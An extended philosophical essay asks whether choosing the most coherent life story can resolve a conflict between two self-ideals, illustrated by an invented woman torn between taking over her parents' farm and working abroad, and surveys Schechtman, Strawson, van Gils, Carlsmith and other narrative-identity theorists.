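# Can a Coherent Life Story Settle a Conflict Between Two Ideals of Who to Be?

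## The conflict to be settled and what a method must do

People judge their conduct partly by the kind of person they want to be. Philosophers of the self have long asked what someone should do when she has two such ideals and cannot live up to both. One answer is that she should see her life as a story and choose the course that makes the story most coherent. Philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Marya Schechtman tie the unity of a person to narrative in this way. Others deny that people live by stories, or that they ought to.

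Ana, an invented person, has a conflict of this kind. She is 40 and the only child of farmers. At 19 she left to train as a surveyor, and she lived in a city she had chosen until she was 33, when her father injured his back. She came home to help for one season and has stayed for seven years. Her parents now want to sign the farm over to her, and her old firm has offered her a post abroad. She wants to be the loyal daughter who takes over the farm, and she wants just as sincerely to be the independent person who leaves it for good.

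Each of these pictures is a self-ideal, a kind of person she wants to be and by which she judges what she does. They are rivals because she holds both sincerely and because success by one standard is failure by the other. Going abroad would count as deserting her parents if Ana judged herself as a loyal daughter, and signing the papers would count as letting other people arrange her life if she judged herself as an independent person. A compromise, such as hiring a manager and coming back for the harvest, would not help much, because she would be handing the family's work to a stranger and would still be answerable to the farm.

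### Schedules and missing facts

Many conflicts look like Ana's but are easier, and some are only scheduling clashes. Van Gils (2019), in *On How Practical Identities Form a Successful Guide for Practical Deliberation*, a doctoral dissertation on divided commitments, describes a parent whose colleagues plan an evening out on the night of her daughter's school performance. She may be sure that she is a parent with a career and still not know where to go that evening. She might choose the outing without ranking her career above her child, since her daughter performs several times a year and the outing clashes with only one performance. How someone ranks her commitments shows over many actions, so a single choice is poor evidence of it.

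For van Gils, deliberation therefore happens on two levels, and it can succeed on one while failing on the other. It succeeds on the level of action when the person chooses something. It succeeds on the level of identity when she has a settled view of the commitments she wants to guide her, a state he calls practical orientation. A scheduling conflict is a problem on the level of action, and more time would solve it. Ana would still count as a deserter by one of her standards however much time she had. If she signed the papers tomorrow out of tiredness, she would have settled what to do but be no clearer about who she wants to be.

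Other conflicts come from not knowing a fact. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should be built to do, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's values don't need to change, because learning where the diamond is would lead him to ask for box B. Ana may be partly in the same position. If her parents would secretly be glad to sell, loyalty does not require what she thinks it does, so it makes sense to ask them and settle the facts first. Suppose, though, that she is still torn after learning that her parents do want her to have the farm, that the accounts are sound and that the post abroad is a good one.

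In *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, Carlsmith describes a businessman who values money and his place at the yacht club. He talks to a social worker and wonders whether he should value what she values. She tells him that he would if he knew how much the poor were suffering, but his job has already taught him more about poverty than she knows. His question is how to value the facts he has, and more facts do not answer it. One could object that he would not really understand poverty until he had sat with starving children. Carlsmith replies that anyone who says the fully informed man must be *moved* by certain facts has either counted values among the facts or given him a set of values in advance, and must then explain why those values and not others.

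The objection has less force against Ana than against the businessman, because she has lived both lives. Carlsmith aims the argument at the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who denies that there are independent facts about value, and he grants that someone who believes in such facts could take the first way out. If one of these lives is in fact better for Ana, her conflict may be a form of ignorance, though one that neither an accountant nor a conversation with her parents could remove.

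### Three ways for a will to divide

Van Gils calls the general condition volitional disunity, in which a person's will pulls in incompatible directions over commitments that define a life. Harry Frankfurt's work on ambivalence is one of his starting points. He traces the condition to three sources. First, two existing commitments can conflict, as when someone wants to be both a good parent and a fun colleague. Second, an existing commitment can conflict with one the person is only considering; his example is someone who cannot tell whether she wants to stay in a relationship or be single. Third, a person can doubt a single commitment, as when the hardships of a career leave someone unsure whether to continue it.

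Ana's will is divided between two commitments she already has. Small changes would make hers a different case. If she had never left home and only pictured independence on bad evenings, she would be weighing a life she knew against one she had imagined. If she had no wish to live elsewhere and were merely worn out by seven years of early mornings, she would have a doubt about farming but no rival ideal. A friend listening to her complain might not be able to tell these cases apart. The difference matters for any method that compares life stories, because in the first variant one of the two stories has no past to draw on, and in the second it does not exist.

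Van Gils calls these commitments practical identities, a term he takes from Korsgaard. In her account, a practical identity is a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. It gives her reasons to act. Because Ana thinks of herself as a loyal daughter, her father's bad back is a reason for her to get up at five, in a way that a neighbour's is not. Van Gils stresses that a practical identity is also an ideal, which the person tries to make true of herself by acting on it. Korsgaard's example is someone who considers herself Charlotte's friend but never thinks of doing anything to make Charlotte happy. Her later conduct shows that she had not really taken on the commitment.

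Two of his distinctions clarify what Ana's ideals are. First, a label is part of her practical identity only if she applies it to herself, or would under ideal conditions. If the village calls her stubborn, that alone does not make stubbornness part of it. Second, a practical identity differs from a social role. "Daughter" is a role that Ana would occupy whatever she did. Someone can play a role competently and give it up without regret, whereas being unable to live out a practical identity feels like a loss. Ana would feel that loss whichever way she went, which is good evidence that both ideals are hers and not just expectations that other people have of her.

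### Which question about identity this is

If Ana goes abroad, her mother may say that she is no longer the same person. That remark can be confused with a question philosophers have studied at length, which is what makes someone the same person over time. In *The Constitution of Selves*, first published in 1996, Schechtman (2018) points out that an amnesia victim who asks "Who am I?" means something different from a confused adolescent who asks the same thing. The amnesiac wants to know which past life is his, which Schechtman calls the reidentification question. The adolescent knows which life is hers and wants to know which traits and values make her who she is, which is the characterization question.

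Ana is in the adolescent's position, but some twenty years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains why her mother's remark is relevant too. Saying that someone has become a different person presupposes that she existed before and still exists, and means that the sort of person she is has changed. On the encyclopedia's account, the properties that define a person in this sense are usually a small part of everything true of her, and they can change over time. A person may even lack some of them. For example, someone with the delusion that he is Napoleon may define himself by being an emperor. This matters for self-ideals, since people often define themselves by something they have not yet become.

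The characterization question is still no less serious than the reidentification question. Philosophers commonly suppose that blame and compensation depend on reidentification, on whether the person in front of us is the one who did the deed or suffered the harm. Schechtman argues, according to Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*, that they depend on characterization instead. She answers the characterization question with narrative self-constitution, the view that people become who they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, subject to constraints on what such a story may contain. We can leave aside the puzzles about survival, brain transplants and fading memory here, since nobody doubts that the woman on the farm and the woman abroad would both be Ana.

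### Why extrapolating a person's values runs into the same problem

The conflict also arises in proposals to work out what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act where many people's wishes agree, once it has worked out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more the people we wished we were". He explains the last clause with the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Fred's wish about who to be is consistent, so one can follow it and disregard his decision to kill. The clause assumes that each person has one such wish, but Ana has two. If she were more the loyal daughter she wishes she were, she would look back on the post abroad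 as a temptation she was right to resist, whereas if she were more the independent person, she would look back on the seven years as a failure of nerve. Yudkowsky remarks that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of a person's other decisions, and that extrapolating the wish to be better can make the outcome less predictable. These remarks describe Ana's difficulty accurately, but they give no reason for following one of her wishes over the other.

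### Three tests

A method for settling Ana's conflict can fail in three separate ways, and it helps to test for each.

A method passes the test of selection if it picks out one ideal. Much advice fails this test. Van Gils uses the name Unification Ideal for the demand that people order their conflicting identities into one harmonious whole, which he finds in Frankfurt, Korsgaard and the narrative philosophers. He objects that Juliet, who is both Romeo's lover and a Capulet, could meet this demand by putting either Romeo or her family first, so she needs some further principle to choose. Telling Ana to unify her ideals likewise doesn't tell her which one to put first.

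Carlsmith shows how hard the further principle is to find by considering three possible sources of a reason to take up one practical identity over another. A person's existing identities can't help when they are what is in doubt; Carlsmith writes that "the accused cannot also be the judge." Full information doesn't answer the businessman's question. Simply choosing does give an answer, but if choosing is what makes an identity valuable, nobody can say that the person chose well or badly. For Ana's purposes, Carlsmith dismisses the first source a little too quickly, because most people have more than two identities, and van Gils notes that a third may tip the balance. The torn parent, who also thinks of herself as someone who keeps promises, may remember that she promised to come to the performance. A promise to her father to take the farm might likewise decide Ana's conflict, but she has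 made none.

The second test is for authority, meaning whether the result has a claim on Ana's own assent. A coin flip would pass the selection test but fail this one. How strong the claim must be is disputed. Christopher Gowans, whom Carlsmith discusses, holds that an idealized version of a person must stay similar enough to her that she could recognize its choices as her own. Carlsmith thinks this gives too much weight to the person as she is. If a sincere young-earth creationist learned for certain that the Bible, read literally, gets the history of the world wrong, he would have a reason to change, however foreign the change seemed beforehand. Yudkowsky is closer to Gowans when one person is helping another. He says a friend should not go beyond what the person would readily agree to, and should accept the person's disagreement as final once they have heard the argument.

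The reasonable standard for Ana lies between these. She need not agree in advance, since that would leave a method nothing to do, but once she has heard the reasons she should be able to accept them as reasons. Rival ideals add a complication of their own, because her assent shows little if she has already chosen between them. She will approve of leaving if she has chosen independence and of staying if she has chosen loyalty. Her assent counts only if she gives it while she still holds both ideals, and the reasons have to be ones she can acknowledge even from the standpoint of the ideal that loses.

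The last test is scope, meaning whether the method works for everyone to whom someone proposes to apply it. If Ana uses a method on herself, it only needs to suit Ana. A counsellor who recommends it to all her clients needs it to suit all of them. A designer who wants to build it into an AI that acts for humankind needs it to work even for people who have never thought of their lives as stories and people who cannot speak for themselves. Van Gils supplies two harder cases. One is a woman who grew up in poverty and cannot imagine herself at college, even when offered a scholarship, because nobody around her has ever gone. A method that consults only the ideals she already has will never find the ideal of going to college. The other is a woman from a Christian home who becomes a revolutionary while remaining a Christian, and is divided over whether violence is ever permissible. Van Gils thinks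 such a division can be part of who a person is. If he is right, a method that always returned a single ideal would do well on selection but misrepresent her.

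## What counts as a narrative of oneself

To settle her conflict by asking which course makes the better story of her life, Ana first has to know what such a story is. Philosophers who connect narrative with the self mean very different things by "narrative". Some mean an account of a whole life up to its end, and others mean little more than a sensible answer to "why did you do that?"

Most of them could accept a minimal definition from the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, which Koks (2023) uses in *A Tale Untold*, a master's thesis on narrative theories of identity. A narrative explains actions and events by fitting them into a meaningful order in time. It shows how one thing led to another, gives each event a context that makes its importance clear, and lets an audience understand the motives and feelings of the people in it. "Left at 19, came back at 33, still there at 40" is true of Ana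 but is only a list. It becomes a narrative when someone explains why she came back and why she stayed.

Rea (2022) writes in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self* that a teller arranges events to bring out what matters to some set of interests, so the same events allow many narratives. Ana's mother might describe the last seven years as a homecoming, and Ana's old colleagues might describe them as an interruption, while agreeing on all the dates. Rea also warns that the claim that narrative makes us who we are would be trivial if it meant only that anyone's life can be told as a story, since the events in any life have causes and consequences. The claims worth debating concern what Ana herself does with a story and what she would lack without one.

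### Schechtman's account of 1996

Narrative self-constitution, Schechtman's answer to the characterization question, is one of the most detailed claims of this kind. According to Koks, Schechtman holds that only individuals who organise their experience into a life story are persons, and that traits, actions and experiences are a person's own because she includes them in that story. On this view, Ana's years as a surveyor belong to her because she understands what she does now as the actions of someone who had those years, not merely because her body was on the building sites.

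The story mostly works in the background. *Literature and the Narrative Self* (Vice, 2003), a critical essay, quotes Schechtman's description of it as "the lens through which we filter our experience and plan for actions." Schechtman's example is a lottery win, where the same sum means something quite different to a very rich person than to someone who has always been poor. Similarly, a surveyor who had never left the city would see the call from Ana's old firm as a promotion, while Ana hears it as an invitation to become someone she used to be.

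Schechtman requires a person's story to have a roughly conventional shape, moving forward through time. Vice notes that Schechtman considers more experimental forms but holds that only traditional linear ones make someone a person. The story must also meet two constraints, one on what the person can explain and one on how the story fits the world.

The *articulation constraint* requires that a person be able to explain, when asked, why she acts, believes and feels as she does. She need not have told anyone her whole life story. Ana meets the constraint if she can say why she gets up at five and why she has not turned the firm down. Schechtman's example of someone who falls short is a man who swears that he feels only affection for his brother, but keeps hurting and undermining him and explains each occasion as an accident that followed from good intentions. His wife can see the hostility,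 which may go back to a childhood in which the brothers competed for their parents' affection and he always lost. Schechtman counts the hostility as part of his story because it explains much of what he does but, since he cannot articulate it, as less fully his than the parts he can explain.

Koks doubts that a narrative of oneself should have to be articulated, since what people say about themselves depends on whom they are talking to. She cites a study by the historian Sönke Neitzel and the psychologist Harald Welzer of how German and Italian soldiers of the Second World War talked about their experiences. The men told their comrades stories that confirmed their shared view of things and told their superiors stories that respected the hierarchy, and accuracy was secondary. Ana, too, will probably explain herself differently to her mother and to her old boss. Koks concludes that a story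 is part of someone's identity if it captures what affects her now, whether or not she can put it into words. If Koks is right, we could not rely on Ana's testimony alone and would have to watch what moves her.

The *reality constraint* requires that the story fit the basic facts and other people's basic view of the world. A person can breach it by getting a fact wrong. *Narrative Identity and Moral Identity* (Westlund 2009), a review of two books, discusses the philosopher Kim Atkins's example of Susan, who is fixated on the mistaken idea that she has royal ancestry. A person can also have the facts right and misread them. The man with the brother remembers every incident but wrongly takes them all for accidents. Schechtman uses his case to discuss articulation, but it also illustrates an error of interpretation.

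Schechtman treats the two sorts of error differently. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview published in niin & näin after her 2014 book, she says that a person cannot deny provable facts about her history, but may misremember some events and need not read their significance as others do. If Ana claimed that she had never lived in the city, her story would fail. If she thought her parents had made too much of the injury, they might be offended, but she would be within her rights. An interpretation can also go too far, as it would if Ana decided that her father had staged the accident and dismissed every hospital record as part of the plot. Schechtman adds that other people can't make a story about someone true by telling it either, so Ana's mother's version has no automatic authority.

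It is harder to say who settles what the basic facts are. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so overlooks the interpretation needed to settle what is intelligible. The objection matters little for dates and addresses, but a good deal for questions like whether Ana's father needed her after the first season. By the autumn, let us say, he could walk again but could not lift. Whether he still needed her depends partly on the condition of his back and partly on a judgement about what a daughter owes her father.

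A story can meet these requirements more or less fully, so on Schechtman's view identity comes in degrees. Vice quotes her requirement that a person's self-conception "coheres to produce a well-defined character." The more the elements of someone's story explain and support one another, the better defined she is. Ana is less well defined than a neighbour who has farmed all his life and never wanted anything else, because much of what she does for one ideal makes no sense in light of the other. But a person can be extremely well defined without being admirable or even content, like a miser whose every act follows from his love of money.

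### How Schechtman loosened the account

Critics objected to the idea of a story that nobody tells. Koks quotes the philosopher Peter Lamarque, who says that there can be no narrative without narration, and Richard Menary, who holds that a narrative always needs an audience. Schechtman had already allowed for *implicit narrative* in 1996, and she later relied on it more heavily. In the niin & näin interview she says that people mostly keep track of their life stories implicitly, without spelling them out even to themselves. For example, she answers the interviewer's questions as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, and this shapes what she writes without her having to think about it.

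Koks points out that "implicit" can mean two things here. Ana's thoughts about her life while she mends a fence are implicit only because they are private, and she could say them aloud if asked. The hostile brother's story is implicit because he is unaware of it. An unconscious story is much harder to use in a decision, because the person cannot compare it with a rival story and somebody else has to infer its content.

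Schechtman made a larger change in 2007, in reply to Galen Strawson, who had denied in *Against Narrativity* (2004) that everyone experiences life as a story. Mackenzie and Poltera describe the revised view in *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (2010), though they think her constraints are too strict. Schechtman now distinguishes the story that makes someone a person from the story that makes her a self. To have a person-narrative, Ana must recognise that she continues over time, that what she did before affects her rights and responsibilities now, and that the present will affect her future. She does not have to feel any warmth towards her past. To have a self-narrative, she must also feel connected to what she did and identify with it, which Schechtman calls empathic access. One person may therefore have a succession of selves during her life.

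Empathic access comes from an argument Schechtman published in 2004, which Beck examines in *Going Narrative*. Schechtman borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian socialist will one day inherit vast estates. He fears that wealth will corrupt him, so he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should not regard the man who asks her to revoke it as him. In Parfit's version, greed has simply replaced the old ideals. Schechtman imagines other ways he might change. He might learn that his comrades are corrupt, or come to see his socialism as a naive response to real injustices. In these versions he still feels the force of what he used to value, although other considerations outweigh it, and Schechtman thinks he has developed, whereas Parfit's Russian has lost himself.

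Beck replies that she has stated a theory here without arguing for it. He cringes at what he did when he was 16, and he could not cringe so hard if he had lost touch with that boy, so a person may be vividly connected to a past self without sympathising with it. This is a reason not to use sympathy to decide who has survived, but the distinction still helps describe what may happen to Ana. If she takes the farm and at 50 can still feel why she wanted to go, her ideal of independence has lost the conflict but is still part of her. If instead she comes across her old field notebooks and they seem like a stranger's, then on the 2007 view her person-narrative goes on, and she still owes what she owed, but one of her selves has ended. The distinction does not determine which outcome she should want, or which ideal should lose.

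*Staying Alive* (2014) moves further from Schechtman's 1996 view, which followed John Locke in taking a person to be a being that can reason, reflect on itself and answer for what it does. She now calls such a being a moral self and distinguishes it from a basic person. A basic person lives a person's life, which is at once biological, psychological and social. That life begins before she can tell stories and can continue after she no longer can. Narrative abilities are necessary for being a moral self but not for being a basic person. Schechtman also compares the unity of a life to that of a piece of music. In a sonata, as in a story, each part gets its character from its place in the whole.

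If music will do, narrative seems to lose its special place, and Schechtman says in the interview that she goes back and forth about this. She is inclined to keep the word "narrative" because understanding a story means occupying the points of view of the characters, the narrator and the reader at once. Ana, unlike a listener at a concert, has to do something similar when she considers the firm's offer as the woman who once left, as the woman who has stayed, and as someone who will have to live with the result.

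### From the story of a whole life to a single explanation

Some philosophers require more of a self-narrative than Schechtman does, and others require less. In *Stories and Selves*, Camp examines the most demanding version, in which a self is the protagonist of a lifelong story and the meaning of each event depends on what it contributes to the ending. Ana could not then know what her seven years on the farm meant until she knew how her life turned out. They would be the beginning of her life's work if she died there at 80, but a detour if she went abroad. She would have to choose an ending before she could interpret the evidence for choosing it.

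MacIntyre also thinks in terms of a whole life, whose unity he compares to that of a quest, but he gives the person less control over it. In the passages that Vice quotes from *After Virtue*, he says that real people differ from fictional characters only in how far they author what they do. They enter society in roles that others have given them, and must learn those roles to understand how people respond to them. Ana did not choose to be the only child of farmers. MacIntyre would ask her to find a story that starts from that fact and that her family and neighbours could follow. She could still leave, but she could not tell her story as if the farm had nothing to do with her.

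Taylor says that grasping our lives in a narrative is a basic condition of making sense of ourselves. Vice points out that Taylor, unlike MacIntyre, does not talk of roles and genres when he argues for this in *Sources of the Self*. On Taylor's account, Ana would not need to know what kind of story she was in, but she would have to understand where she stands in terms of how she got there and where she is heading. He argues that people cannot help trying to give their lives meaning, and so they understand themselves in narrative. Vice accepts the premise but rejects the inference. A woman might find her life meaningful because she loves her children and the hills behind her house, without ever connecting them into a development.

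Arca (2018), in *Opaque Selves*, reconstructs the different route by which the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur reaches narrative. Ricoeur thinks people cannot know themselves by looking inward, only by interpreting signs, symbols and texts, including the histories and fictions of their culture. Because a life is spread out over time, and he thinks people make sense of time by telling stories, self-understanding takes the form of a story. If he is right, Ana cannot settle her conflict by waiting to feel which ideal is the real one. She has to interpret what she has done, using the stories she grew up on, perhaps the prodigal son or the emigrant who made good. Like MacIntyre, he is concerned with the whole life, since he doubts that someone could give her life an ethical character without gathering it into a narrative. He also distinguishes staying the same by keeping the same traits (*idem*)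 from staying the same by keeping one's word while one's traits change (*ipse*). Ana could therefore become a different sort of person abroad and still be constant in a way that matters, for instance by visiting every winter as she said she would.

David Velleman requires much less of a life but more of the person narrating it. In "The Self as Narrator" (2005) he describes someone who narrates what she is doing and lets what she has already told herself constrain what she does next. If Ana tells herself at breakfast that she will fix the pump today, this gives her a reason to fix it, because otherwise she will have told herself something false, and her story comes true because she acts on it. Daniel Dennett had concluded that a self is a fictional character, since people make up stories about themselves. Velleman agrees that they do, but he thinks people really are the characters they invent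 when the stories guide what they do.

Ana, who cannot decide whether to leave or stay, could tell herself "I am the one who leaves" and become that person by packing. But the story that she is the one who stays would be just as reliably self-fulfilling. Velleman helps by explaining how a story about the future can be accurate without being a prediction from evidence, so neither of Ana's stories is simply a fiction while the matter is open. His explanation gives her no ground for telling one rather than the other, though, and if she told one at random she would be doing what Carlsmith calls simply choosing.

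In *The Mess Inside* (2012), Peter Goldie defends only a narrative *sense* of self, which people have when they think about parts of their lives as a storyteller would. He drops the claim that stories make the self. Koks explains his view through the gap between a person remembering and her past self. She may now know more than she did then, feel differently about what happened, or judge it differently. When Ana remembers telling the firm that she would be back by spring, she knows now that she would not be, she is sad about it though she was cheerful at the time, and she thinks she ought to have asked for proper leave. For Goldie, thinking about the past from both points of view is already narrative, and Ana could do it for that one phone call without having any story of her life.

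John Christman uses a still weaker notion, as Westlund describes it. A person meets his condition if she reflects on a sequence of events in her life and can make sense of them in terms that others share. Westlund suspects that "narrative" here has become shorthand for whatever people produce when they make sense of themselves. Some good explanations may not meet even this condition. She imagines a newly married man out late with friends. When one of them asks why he has not called his wife, he realises that he is married now and that being married means calling. This explains what he ought to do and who he is without mentioning his past or future.

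Vice turns this spread of meanings into a dilemma. If the narrative view is only that people should be able to explain their actions to others, she thinks it is probably true and leaves little to argue about. If it is that we are characters in a story, it is distinctive but seems plainly false. Schechtman would deny that these are the only options. In the niin & näin interview, she says that a self-understanding can be narrative even if the life does not resemble a novel. Still, anyone who wants a story to settle Ana's conflict needs one of the stronger versions, because Ana can explain in a sentence why she would stay or why she would leave. Only a story covering much more of her life could make one choice fit better than the other, and the more it has to cover, the less safely one can assume that she has such a story.

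### Habits as a rival to the untold story

The idea of implicit narrative was meant to explain how someone's past can shape what she does even when she isn't thinking about it. Miyahara and Tanaka (2023), in *Narrative self-constitution as embodied practice*, argue that habit explains this better. They draw on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who saw a habit as an ability to respond to a kind of situation, not a fixed link between a stimulus and a movement. Someone who moves to a country where guests take off their shoes at the door has to remind herself at first. After a while she does it without thinking, and she does it differently in a crowded hallway than in an empty one. She also comes to see the doorway as a place to take off her shoes. Her past shapes what she does, and no untold story is needed to explain how.

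Miyahara and Tanaka keep the idea of self-narrative but treat it as something an embodied person does. They distinguish the "I" that a story is about from the "I" that tells it, and argue that bodily habit shapes both. For Ana, habit's role in the first "I" means that a true story must include what she has become used to, such as seeing a sagging gate as a job to do. Its role in the second is more troubling, because she also tells the story as someone with seven years of farm habits. After a month of surveying, she might tell it differently and just as honestly. A counsellor who took this seriously would want to hear Ana's account in more than one place.

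Habits are poor evidence of someone's ideals, though, because people also repeat things they hate. Ana's ease with the animals is evidence that she could live on the farm, but not that she wants to be someone who does. Miyahara and Tanaka also accept that the body shapes self-narratives in ways other than habit, such as trauma. If Ana still tenses up when the phone rings late at night, the cause may be a single call about her father.

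### What Schechtman wanted the account to explain

Schechtman developed her account in answer to theories on which a person continues over time through overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, beliefs and traits that change only gradually, not to help people choose between ideals. A standard objection to these theories is that such continuity is too weak to explain why people answer only for their own actions, or why they care about their own future in a special way. Parfit accepted that these practices might lack a real basis and suggested that we consider revising them. Schechtman replied, as she recalls in the niin & näin interview, that narrative supplies a deeper unity that makes sense of them. Her account thus explains why Ana must answer for having left at 19 and why the happiness of the woman who will live abroad or on the farm concerns her now.

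Ana's narrative also determines which traits and actions are hers, and both ideals qualify. Each has a long history in her life and fits the facts, and she can explain what she does for the sake of either, so together they satisfy the reality and articulation constraints. These constraints test only whether an ideal is hers, and they have shown that both are.

In *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, Schechtman distinguishes the claim that someone must have a self-narrative to be a moral agent from the claim that the narrative's content determines the truth about her moral character. Schechtman thinks the reasons for the first claim show how to understand the second without implying that people are whatever they think they are. Choosing between ideals by narrative coherence requires a third claim, that a person ought to become whatever her most coherent narrative would make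 her. One could accept both of Schechtman's claims and reject this one. Ana may need some story to be answerable at all, and that story may describe her truly, without giving her a reason to go on in the same way.

Some philosophers do argue for the further step. Two of them, in a volume that Westlund reviews, ask which of the possible versions of herself a person should become. Mackenzie proposes that someone in Ana's position imagine several self-narratives and work out which makes the most sense, checking each against her memory, her body, her culture and the people around her. Jan Bransen proposes that she imagine living as each version and choose the one that would leave her with the most satisfaction and the least regret. Ana might get different answers from them, because taking over the farm could make the best sense of her last seven years and still be the choice she would regret.

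## Whether the person lives by a story at all

Mackenzie proposes that Ana imagine several self-narratives and see which makes the most sense. This works only if Ana cares how well a story makes sense of her life, and Galen Strawson thinks some people do not care about this at all. If he is right, comparing life stories fails the test of scope because it does not suit everybody, and a counsellor would have to find out whether it suits Ana before using it with her.

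### Strawson's two theses

Strawson argues in *Against Narrativity* that writers on narrative often conflate two claims, which he calls the psychological and ethical Narrativity theses. The first is that ordinary human beings experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories. The second is that experiencing one's life this way is good, and that nobody lives well or becomes a full person without it.

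He disputes the psychological thesis that people see their lives as stories and live them as stories. He writes "Narrative" with a capital letter to restrict the word to a person's outlook on her own life. Without that restriction, the thesis would be trivially true, since any human life could be the subject of a good biography, and he grants that a dog's life could be too. He also finds it trivial to call making coffee a narrative just because you have to think ahead and do things in the right order.

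Either thesis could be true without the other, so there are four positions. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people are always telling stories about themselves and that this is a form of bad faith, so he accepted the psychological thesis and rejected the ethical one. Strawson thinks the Stoics did much the same. He reads Plutarch as holding the reverse view, that people are not all Narrative by nature but need to become so. Strawson says most academics who write on the subject accept both theses, while he rejects both.

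A counsellor should care which position is correct. If both theses were true, she could ask any client for his story and work from that. If only the ethical thesis were true, she would have to teach some clients to think in stories before she compared any. If only the psychological thesis were true, her clients would arrive with stories, but she would have reason to distrust the stories. If Strawson is right, she has to find out whether each client lives by a story.

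### Diachronic and Episodic people

Strawson's case against the psychological thesis begins with a difference in how people experience themselves. A person can think of herself both as a human being with a date of birth and a history, and as an inner presence, the "self" that is having this thought now. A *Diachronic* person naturally feels that this self was there in the more distant past and will be there in the more distant future. An *Episodic* person does not, although she knows that she has existed all along as a human being. Henry James wrote of one of his early books as if a distant relation had produced it, though he had no doubt that he had written it himself.

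Strawson's main example is himself. He remembers falling out of a boat, and remembers it from the inside, with the water rushing up toward him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self now remembering it. He thinks he is noticing a fact, that this self was not there, rather than failing to feel something. He also has no great interest in his past, little concern for his future, and no sense of his life as a narrative of any kind.

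Suppose that Ana left home at 19 and waited on a station platform with one bag. If she is Diachronic, she remembers leaving as something she herself did, perhaps with pride or guilt. If she is Episodic, she may remember the cold and the weight of the bag just as vividly, and she knows that she was the one who left, but the girl on the platform seems to her like someone else.

Few people are purely Episodic or purely Diachronic. Strawson says an Episodic may feel that an old embarrassment did happen to her, or that her death will, and a Diachronic may feel disconnected from a period of her life that she remembers well. He supposes, without giving evidence, that genes determine the basic temperament, but he allows that where someone falls between the two can change with her health, her activities and especially her age. He denies that Episodics are cut off from their pasts. Years of practice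 shape a musician's playing even if she recalls none of the sessions, and seven years with animals could likewise have made Ana patient without her ever thinking of those years as a lesson in patience.

### Four separable traits

Someone can feel that she was there in the past without seeing her life as a story, so being Diachronic is not enough to make a person Narrative. Strawson distinguishes three further traits. *Form-finding* is a tendency to look for unity or pattern in one's life, or in long stretches of it. *Story-telling* is a tendency to see one's life as fitting some recognised kind of story. It need not involve invention, since a good journalist connects events without falsifying them. *Revision* is the unconscious falsification of one's past while telling it. A deliberate lie becomes revision only when the liar comes to believe it.

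If Ana notices that she has twice left people who relied on her, and wonders what that shows about her, she is form-finding. If she thinks of herself as the prodigal child come home, she is also story-telling. If she now sincerely believes she always meant to stay, although she told the firm she would be back by spring, she is revising.

Story-telling is one kind of form-finding, so nobody tells stories about her life without looking for form in it. Strawson sees no other necessary connection among the four traits. He thinks that Stendhal was probably an Episodic who looked for form. He can also imagine a Diachronic whose life has been one disconnected thing after another and who has no wish to find a pattern in it. On his account, a Narrative outlook requires at least form-finding of the story-telling kind, but not even a Diachronic outlook beyond that. He uses the traits to classify other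 people's views of what living narratively involves, and then to classify himself.

| | Diachronic | Form-finding | Story-telling | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's view | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sartre's view | not his concern | yes | yes | yes |
| Schechtman's view of 1996 | yes | yes | yes | not required |
| Strawson himself | no | no | no | no |

Schechtman's entry in the "revision" column reflects her requirement that a self-narrative be essentially accurate. Strawson concedes that his own entry there is the most vulnerable, since nobody is aware of revising while doing it.

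The scheme helps with Ana because a counsellor could easily ask about the wrong trait. Suppose Ana says that of course it was she who left, and that she feels it every time she passes the station. This shows that she is Diachronic, but a method that compares stories for their coherence works only if the client looks for form in her life. She must also count continuing a pattern as a reason to act, which is not one of the four traits. Ana could see a clear pattern in her life and agree that staying would continue it, yet think that this was no reason to stay. Someone who has always given way to her parents may see that pattern clearly and want to break it.

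### Whether a good life can do without all four

Strawson argues against the ethical thesis by giving examples of people who lived well without the traits, and he claims that what we value in a life does not depend on them. Some people suspect that an Episodic could not be a loyal friend. Strawson replies with Montaigne, who was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie and judged himself better at friendship than at anything else, although he complained of a grotesquely bad memory. Strawson thinks a gift for friendship shows in how someone is now, not in how well she recalls or treasures what the friends once did together. But the example supports him less than he suggests, because Montaigne's remark is about his memory, and a man can forget most of his past and still feel that whatever happened in it happened to him.

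Strawson's argument about self-understanding is stronger. He points out that when people learn in psychotherapy how something in early childhood affects them now, the explanations often come piecemeal. Ana might learn that she reads disapproval into any pause because of her father's silences, and separately that she works hard because an aunt once called her lazy. Both discoveries would help her, and they need not form a story. Strawson would rather a patient gain many separate insights than a narrative, which he thinks would almost inevitably falsify them, partly because retelling the past tends to alter it.

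He also denies that a proper sense of responsibility requires being Diachronic. He accepts that his past has special emotional and moral relevance to him, as the past of the human being he is. In "Episodic Ethics" (2007), a passage of which Arca quotes, he suggests that thinking about one's own story can do moral harm. We have many unflattering words for people pleased with their own goodness, such as "smug" and "self-righteous", and we seem to think that a good person does not know how good she is. On this view, Ana would do better to get up at five because the animals need feeding than because the loyal daughter in her story would do so.

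Strawson's warning is fair about one kind of story, but Arca answers on Ricoeur's behalf that people do not start telling their stories in order to admire themselves. They start because someone else asks who they are and what they have done, and they owe an answer. When Ana's father asks whether she means to stay, her account of herself has to cover what he can count on from her as much as her own merits. Strawson's complaint therefore applies only to people who dwell on their stories.

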